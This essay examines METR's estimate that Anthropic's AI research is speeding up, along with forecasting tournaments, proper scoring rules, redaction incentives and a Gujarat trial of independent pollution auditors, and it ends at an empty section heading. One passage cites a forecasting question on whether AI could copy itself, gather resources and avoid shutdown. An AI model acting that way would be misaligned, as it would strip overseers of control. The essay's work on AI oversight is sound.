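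In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In the most aggressive version of their August model, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance. They now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

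The five-month lead depends on how one compares the two numbers, because 1.7 is the speedup of all progress, while the scenario's 1.9 covers only software. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about half of progress came from software. On that assumption, a software multiplier of 1.9 speeds up overall progress by a factor of (1.9 + 1)/2 = 1.45, and an overall speedup of 1.7 requires a software multiplier of 2.4. The scenario passes 2.4 early in 2027, so the lead would be two or three months. METR also wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the software multiplier would be at most 1.6, and the scenario would have been too fast.

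Still, the central estimate suggests that the original forecast for late 2026 was about right or slightly too low, and that the more cautious revisions were less accurate. The team may have overcorrected after a bad year, as American missile analysts perhaps did after 1961. It also had another reason to lower its estimate, since METR's 2025 trial had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI.

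Other people in the same circle also guessed low. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt's forecast for the year was low too. Cotra wrote that the result pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. These people had more reason than almost anyone to report a high number. Fear of raising a false alarm may have lowered their forecasts, or they may have had poor evidence. Readers can't tell which from the published forecasts.

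The team mixed its aims with its forecasts when it responded to METR's finding. In the same post, it called for an industry-wide pause and offered several extrapolations, with dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. It said it had published quickly because of the urgency, at the risk of some modelling errors. The agreement between the extrapolations is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic and its staff.

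### Why a scoring rule can reward honesty

Forecasting tournaments try to make accuracy pay. They usually ask for probabilities and score them after the event. The Brier score, the most common method, charges a penalty of (r − o)², where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who really believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

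The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when the reported probability r equals the believed probability p and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Someone who believes 20% and reports 20% expects a penalty of 0.16, while reporting 50% to sound more worried raises it to 0.25.

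Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast r and the outcome o, someone who believed a risk was 20% likely would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% and only 0.20 for reporting zero. Forecasters would therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting zero for every risk they thought less likely than not.

A proper rule still has to compete with whatever else the forecaster wants. Suppose the Brier penalty is multiplied by a stake s, and the forecaster gains g for each unit by which r rises, through donations or attention. The best report is then

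r = p + g/(2s).

With g = 0.2 and s = 1, a forecaster who believes 20% reports 30%. Someone with the same belief who gains equally from being reassuring reports 10%. Raising the stake s tenfold changes the two reports to 21% and 19%. A small prize for accuracy will therefore do little to restrain someone whose career depends on giving an alarming or a reassuring answer.

Prizes for finishing first can encourage forecasters to exaggerate their confidence. If the honest probability on each of ten independent questions is 80%, a contestant who reports 100% on all of them has an 11% chance of a perfect score, which no contestant who reports 80% can match. Organisers can avoid this by paying forecasters according to their scores instead of their ranks.

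Scored forecasters and safety advocates also overlap somewhat. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard and helped write *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the largest panels on AI, has received substantial grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. If donors' worries had driven the institute's results, its estimates would probably have been higher than those it has generally reported.

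### What the panels predicted

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes 169 forecasters, about half subject experts and half superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier, mostly unrelated questions. They worked for four months, first alone and then in teams, and were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that helped others be accurate. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

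Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also included questions about the next few years, and nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had on average given about a 10% probability to the outcomes of the four AI benchmark questions that the institute scored, and experts about 25%.

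The superforecasters, whom the institute had picked for accuracy, were further off on AI than the experts, who were also badly wrong. A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, but it doesn't give them knowledge of AI. Many superforecasters earned their reputations on political questions, where predicting little change is often wise, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts worse. The forecasts were also made before ChatGPT's release.

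Respondents to a later survey about AI progress in 2025 overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies, predicting only about half of what those companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, whose slight lead could easily have been chance. If alarm about the future had badly distorted people's judgement of the next twelve months, the first group should have done clearly worse.

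METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, is the study closest to the question of research speed. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period ending before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute includes gains from both chips and algorithms, as does Anthropic's example of a doubling.

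The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The question remains open. The two-year period must begin by the end of 2026. If progress ran at twice the old rate in the first year, it would need to run at about four times the old rate in the second.

METR also asked both groups to imagine that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, so the two groups nearly agreed about speed.

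The superforecasters and the experts disagreed much more about the four extreme events METR asked about, which included disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. A gap remained even when METR asked them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Many superforecasters thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would stop fast research from transforming the world so quickly. METR warned that the sample was tiny and the experts unrepresentative, because it had invited them for their experience with machine learning or with forecasting AI.

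*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's larger and more regular effort, monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May. The institute asked when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

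Here the superforecasters' forecasts were slightly more alarming than the experts'. Both groups' forecasts were decades later than that of Lifland and colleagues, who in November gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but that can't explain most of a twenty-year difference. The panel will have been badly wrong if such AI arrives before 2028, while someone who gave it a 50% chance will lose only a little credibility if it doesn't.

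### Questions that nobody can score

Forecasts can be scored only if people can observe the outcome within a reasonable time. Most people who make forecasts about 2100 will not live long enough to be rewarded for accuracy, and no one would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the deadline is close. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 3% chance this decade, another gives it 0.38%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier penalties are 0.0009 and 0.00001, both practically zero. The outcome favours the second forecast by odds of only 1.03 to 1, although the first probability was about eight times as high. Telling the two forecasters apart would take many similar questions, because this one resolves only once.

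The Forecasting Research Institute has tried paying people to predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say. The method can reward forecasters within weeks, and it works if the other group is honest and well informed. But if both groups share a mistake, it rewards forecasters for repeating the mistake. In 2022 it would have rewarded a superforecaster for guessing that other superforecasters would say 2035 for the mathematics medal.

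Forecasts about a developer's research speed are also hard to score because the data are private. Tournament organisers could ask whether AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, but they would need Anthropic, or an assessor it had given access, to supply the answer. The company would then be judging a question in which it had a stake.

When a forecasting question has no clear answer, organisers can often find a related one that does. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who predicted the result of a randomised trial before seeing it. The trial tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. A similar survey could ask forecasters to predict the result of the next study of AI-assisted programmers. Forecasters who did well on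 such questions would deserve only somewhat more attention on the larger ones, because predicting a trial and predicting the next decade are different skills.

### A collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in 2023 with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants were all subject experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

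The worried and sceptical forecasters read each other's arguments, talked, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their views. Hardly anyone changed sides. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Poor communication was therefore not the main cause of the disagreement. The two groups began with very different views about how quickly the world changes and which side had to prove its case.

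One of the best questions participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, or one percentage point out of twenty. The project can't show how much incentives contributed to the disagreement, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks.

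The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore concerned how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm.

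## METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of the internal data that outside forecasters lack. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to judge METR's credibility as well as its estimate.

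The assessment occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measurements from separate stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

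METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Still, METR got better access than it had expected, and it alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Some of the most useful data were the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

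### The benchmark estimate

METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

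The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how hard the benchmark tasks are. Difficulty matters because Anthropic's best models are getting close to the maximum score on many benchmarks. Only a few very hard tasks then separate two strong models, and the estimated gap between them depends on how much harder one assumes those tasks are than the rest. With other assumptions, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

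An assessor could have defended an estimate as high as 2.9 to alarm people or as low as 1.1 to reassure them. METR's estimate of 1.9 is near the middle, so there is no sign that it picked an extreme, but the data gave it little reason to prefer 1.9 to nearby figures.

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison is misleading and 1.9 could still be right.

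dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and thought a mixed explanation fitted quite well: a large one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The distinction matters for forecasts, since a jump raises the level of ability once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it.

METR's overall judgement of "about 2" also rests on evidence the public can't see. Most but not all of the team agreed with it, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

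### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, AI had mainly helped people do research.

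Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

A commenter in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposed a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from a new training method a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that speedup, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models also began improving roughly twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

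This explanation fits the public data well, and METR's statement about late 2025 is partly consistent with it. It explains less well why progress was still fast a year later, unless the new method keeps producing gains for that long, as nostalgebraist thinks it did at OpenAI. METR presumably had reasons for preferring AI help as the explanation for October 2026, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted them. Outsiders are therefore much better able to check whether progress sped up than whether AI caused the speedup.

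The table lists the figures a reader could take from the assessment and the responses to it. The 1.7 comes from Lifland and colleagues, who wanted to isolate the effect of AI. If the causes of a doubling multiply together and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

| What the figure measures | How many times as fast |
|---|---|
| Staff's own work with the best internal model, in October polls | 12 |
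| Benchmark index, highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 |
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, METR's overall judgement | about 2 |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's progress, counting only the effect of AI | 1.7 |
| Benchmark index after a one-time jump, dprkay's fit | 1.6 |
| Benchmark index with all developers included | 1.4 |
| Benchmark index, lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 |

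A writer could accurately quote either 12 or 1.1. The 12 is the least reliable of these numbers, and it is also the most misleading if someone presents it as the speed of AI progress, because it is a labour uplift.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, calculated how much faster researchers would have to be if AI had doubled overall progress.

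The first step separates better algorithms from bigger training runs. Suppose a share s of normal progress comes from algorithms, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If algorithms improve x times as fast as before, the overall acceleration factor F is

F = s × x + (1 − s), so x = 1 + (F − 1)/s.

For overall progress to become twice as fast, algorithmic progress must become 3 times as fast if algorithms supply half of normal progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

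The second step converts faster algorithmic progress into faster researchers. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI help does not supply more of it. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which progress depends on labour and experiment compute like this:

research output = labour^a × compute^(1 − a).

If the two matter equally, a is ½. With compute unchanged, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of x then requires a labour uplift of x², which is 4 to 9 for x between 2 and 3.

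The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes progress faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it needs a growing labour uplift to maintain its new speed. Cotra put the uplift needed by November at perhaps 10, based on judgement rather than a formula. A hypothetical example shows that this is reasonable. If each improvement now takes 25% more research output than it otherwise would, and labour has to make up the whole difference, the uplift must rise by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56. A starting uplift of 6.25 would become about 9.8.

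A tenfold uplift is a very strong claim. Cotra uses the term to mean that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, not just coding, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up that much no matter how many people it hired.

The result depends heavily on how much of the doubling AI caused and on the exponent a. The next table varies both, assuming that algorithms supply half of normal progress, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, and leaving out the third step.

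| Share of the doubling due to AI | Acceleration factor from AI alone | Labour uplift if a = 0.7 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 1.74 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 21 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 39 |

If nostalgebraist is right that AI caused only a fifth of the doubling, researchers may be less than twice as fast as they used to be. Using METR's figure of 80%, they could be anywhere from about 4 to about 21 times as fast.

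The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that faster researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips. They could not do so under the strict bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. If half of the time spent on algorithms were spent waiting for experiments, AI help could at most double algorithmic progress. Overall progress would then be at most 1.5 times as fast, so AI help could not have doubled it.

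Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the observed doubling rules out such strict views, some of which economists have endorsed, but that a shortage of compute could still slow research later. This is a good argument if AI help caused most of the speedup. If a new training method made progress easier instead, researchers could still be stuck waiting for experiments, and Davidson accepts that some of the recent progress came from such methods.

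Cotra found that the tenfold estimate matched the staff polls "surprisingly well". The match is weak evidence, because almost any poll result between 4 and 20 would have fit METR's figures. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's staff overstated the value of their work by the same proportion, their figure of 12 would fall to between 6 and 8.

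Speed is also hard to define for someone who runs several AI agents at once. METR (2026) found in February that its measurements of time per task were unreliable for programmers who worked this way. Kwa (2026) avoids that problem by basing its calculation on Anthropic's code output, though others at METR disagreed with its conclusion that researchers' output had more than doubled. The evidence suggests a large uplift by October, but not specifically an uplift of 10.

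Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. This is plausible, but the benchmark figures alone do not establish it. The main estimate is just under 2. The policy also compares progress with the company's fastest earlier rate, and METR thought Anthropic's progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow.

### What METR stands to gain or lose

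Chan and Huamani reported that METR took no payment from Anthropic and is funded by donations. METR did accept free tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure and bill for use of their models, and used them mostly to analyse the data. It also acknowledges on its website that companies have given it tokens for its own research and engineering. Although METR took no cash from Anthropic, free tokens are worth money to an organisation that would otherwise buy them.

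Access is probably worth more to METR than the tokens are. An organisation that assesses AI companies can't do much of its work if they shut it out, and no law obliges Anthropic to let it in. METR admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even without a threat, an assessor who expects to ask for data again next year has a reason to phrase a criticism gently or let a small dispute go. Companies can also choose which assessors to invite back, so the ones with the most access may be the least troublesome, even if each of them is honest.

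This pressure is limited because a public departure by METR would now embarrass Anthropic. In September, Anthropic publicly committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. In October, it began giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have, as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it does not depend on Anthropic alone, although a reputation for causing trouble at one company could make the others reluctant to work with it.

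One member of the METR team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work. Those are sensible precautions, and declining the offer removes the most obvious worry. But other METR staff might want to work at Anthropic one day, and reviewing one person's work doesn't address that incentive.

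Critics had questioned METR's independence before the assessment came out. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The law would not let an accountant with such ties audit a company. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

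Critics of METR's funding point to its indirect links to Anthropic. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant to reach METR but admits having no proof. Bass (2026) went much further in a post on X, alleging that METR can't risk harming Anthropic because METR's funders' wealth depends on Anthropic's shares, and that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The payroll claim is false if taken literally, since METR takes no pay from Anthropic.

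If the ties are as close as Gyges believes, they would give METR a reason to favour Anthropic, but it is unclear whether a high or a low estimate of research speed would do that. Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares, so a high figure was useful. A high figure also supported its chief executive's call for slower AI development, made during METR's assessment. METR had its own reason to prefer a high figure, since it exists because its staff and donors take the risks of AI seriously. But a low figure would have better supported the claim in Anthropic's August report that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research.

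Most of these motives favour a high estimate, so METR's figure did not go against METR's own interests. Anthropic had also told investors three days earlier that it might soon cross its threshold, so METR risked little by publishing a figure of about 2. The finding doesn't show what METR would have done if its estimate had contradicted Anthropic's account.

METR's criticism of Anthropic is better evidence of its independence. In May it publicly faulted Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it disputed the August wording about the threshold. METR's team had also not expected a large acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. Ties to Anthropic could still have softened judgements that readers cannot check, such as how serious a redaction was.

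### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. In return, METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic did so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main omissions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found it hard to describe some redactions without revealing the redacted information.

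Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. For example, a rival could learn from a figure for algorithmic progress that a line of research is worth copying. Anyone worried about a race between AI companies has good reason to want Anthropic to keep some of this secret.

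METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. It objected that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This is a problem even for readers who trust METR to be honest. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. If the data were public, outsiders might notice an interpretation that both groups missed, as nostalgebraist tried to do with the benchmark scores.

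Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for its conclusions is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR already used the hidden evidence to arrive at "about 2", so the redactions are not a reason to raise the estimate further. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let officials see the full report without giving it to rivals.

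### What silence normally reveals

People often assume that a company that hides evidence must be hiding bad news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed when this is correct. Suppose a developer's acceleration factor is equally likely to be 1.2, 2.4 or 3.0. The developer knows the figure and can either prove it with documents it can't forge or say nothing. It wants regulators to believe the lowest figure possible.

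If developers always stayed silent, regulators would assume the average, 2.2. A developer with a factor of 1.2 would therefore publish its documents. Regulators would then know that a silent developer has a factor of 2.4 or 3.0, and would assume 2.7. A developer with a factor of 2.4 would then gain by publishing too. Only a developer with a factor of 3.0 has nothing to gain, so regulators can treat silence as proof of 3.0. Economists call this process unravelling.

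Unravelling depends on disclosure not harming the developer. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when it does, for example by helping competitors. Suppose publishing the documents harms the developer as much as regulators raising their estimate of its factor by 0.8. A developer with a factor of 1.2 still publishes, because otherwise regulators would assume at least 2.2. But a developer with a factor of 2.4 stays silent, because publishing could lower the regulators' estimate by at most 0.6, from 3.0 to 2.4. If the harm is equivalent to a rise of 2, no developer publishes.

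| Cost of publishing | Who publishes | What regulators should assume about a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | developers at 1.2 and 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | developers at 1.2 only | 2.4 or 3.0, average 2.7 |
| 2 | nobody | any of the three, average 2.2 |

*All figures are illustrations.*

If disclosure would do a developer enough harm, regulators can infer nothing from its silence, even though every developer still wants them to believe the lowest figure. Anthropic cites this kind of harm, a commercial one, as its reason for redacting. If the redacted details really would help competitors a lot, a company would redact them whether its evidence was reassuring or alarming.

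A developer that wants investors to believe a high figure has the opposite incentive, and if it could disclose the figure freely, its silence would suggest 1.2. Anthropic had both audiences, so an outsider who distrusted the commercial reason would still not know whether to raise or lower the estimate.

An assessor with access can make disclosure less harmful to a company by publishing a conclusion without the confidential details behind it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, but METR could still report that it had found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. When a summary would reveal almost nothing confidential, commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for withholding it, and there is again reason to be suspicious of a company that stays silent.

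For that reason, a check that Anthropic cancelled is more troubling than many of the redactions. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR could presumably have reported the result as a rough fraction, of little use to a competitor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute and says outside evaluators would monitor such figures, so Anthropic can't regard the whole subject as secret.

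This also has innocent explanations. Sorting experiments into safety work and capability work is difficult, and the check would have taken up staff time while the company was preparing to sell shares. The result would also have reflected Anthropic's priorities more than its speed, so its absence barely affects the estimate of 2. But Anthropic, unlike METR and the public, knew roughly how it spent its computing power when it dropped the check.

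## Changing who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and proposals for AI

METR needed Anthropic's permission to do its assessment, and it will need permission again for another. Auditors in many industries depend even more directly on the companies they audit, which choose and pay them. In 2009 four economists and the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, began a randomised trial of having someone else choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that most of the false reports disappeared.

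### Auditors hired by the plants they audited

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

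The audit reports had little credibility. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings. The regulator hardly looked at the results, and industry asked a court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed them up.

The researchers sent independent engineers to some of these plants to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and only 7% above it. The engineers found 19% just under the limit and 59% above it. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the legal limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' measurements.

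The engineers' readings did not bunch under the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply or if the regulator had set a limit that most plants could just meet. Bunching in the auditors' readings alone would not have proved that the auditors were lying, because either explanation could have accounted for it.

Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who invents a number to save the cost of measuring may write down a figure just under the limit, however much the plant actually pollutes. So part of the error probably came from auditors skipping measurements, which sometimes made a client look worse than it was.

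### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

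In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Under the new rules, the auditors' excess of legal readings fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors still reported 39% of dust readings just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

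In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

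### Which part did the work

The trial does not show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few plants per group for a clear answer.

Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But auditors under the new rules had reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, so the bonus can't explain everything. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they feared checks there too. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus.

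A simple model shows why the parts probably needed each other. Suppose a false reading earns the auditor g in bribes and future business. Someone catches it with probability q, and the auditor then loses d. Lying pays if

g > q × d.

Random assignment and central payment reduce g, because the auditor can no longer win the client's next contract by being lenient. Re-measurement raises q. Higher pay raises d, because a better-paid auditor has more to lose if they lose the job. If nobody checks, q is zero and higher pay makes no difference. Duflo and colleagues likewise concluded that, without monitoring, auditors would have pocketed the extra money or passed it back to their clients.

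METR took no payment from Anthropic, so paying assessors from a central fund would do little to change its incentives. But METR could lose access, so the closest equivalent of Gujarat's reform would be a rule that Anthropic must admit whichever assessor a third party sends.

### Why a research speedup is harder to audit

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor because both used the same standard methods on the same chimney. Assessors have no agreed method for measuring an acceleration factor. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a second assessor could reach a very different figure from the first even if both were honest. Paying assessors to agree would mostly teach them to guess each other's assumptions.

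A second team could still check the inputs to an estimate, such as the dates when staff got access to each model, the computing power used in training, and the survey answers. It would probably have caught the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a no in February. The two teams could also agree on a formula before seeing the data, so that any remaining difference between their estimates would have to come from the facts.

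Spot checks work less well when there are few reports. If each reading in Gujarat had an independent 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI developer that publishes two risk reports a year would be checked about once every two and a half years, so a regulator would do better to check every report.

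Only a handful of organisations can assess a leading AI developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Random assignment among so few gives the developer the same assessors repeatedly. Changing assessors also wastes effort, since each one needs weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client.

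Random assignment would be useful even if every assessor were honest, because a developer could still get a biased estimate by choosing whom to hire. Suppose, as an invented example, that five honest assessors would give estimates scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A developer that knows their leanings can expect a figure of about 1.5 if it hires the one with the lowest estimate, or about 2.5 if it wants to impress investors and hires the one with the highest. Choosing by lot gives 2 on average, though any single draw may still be far off.

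### Who would choose, pay and dismiss AI assessors

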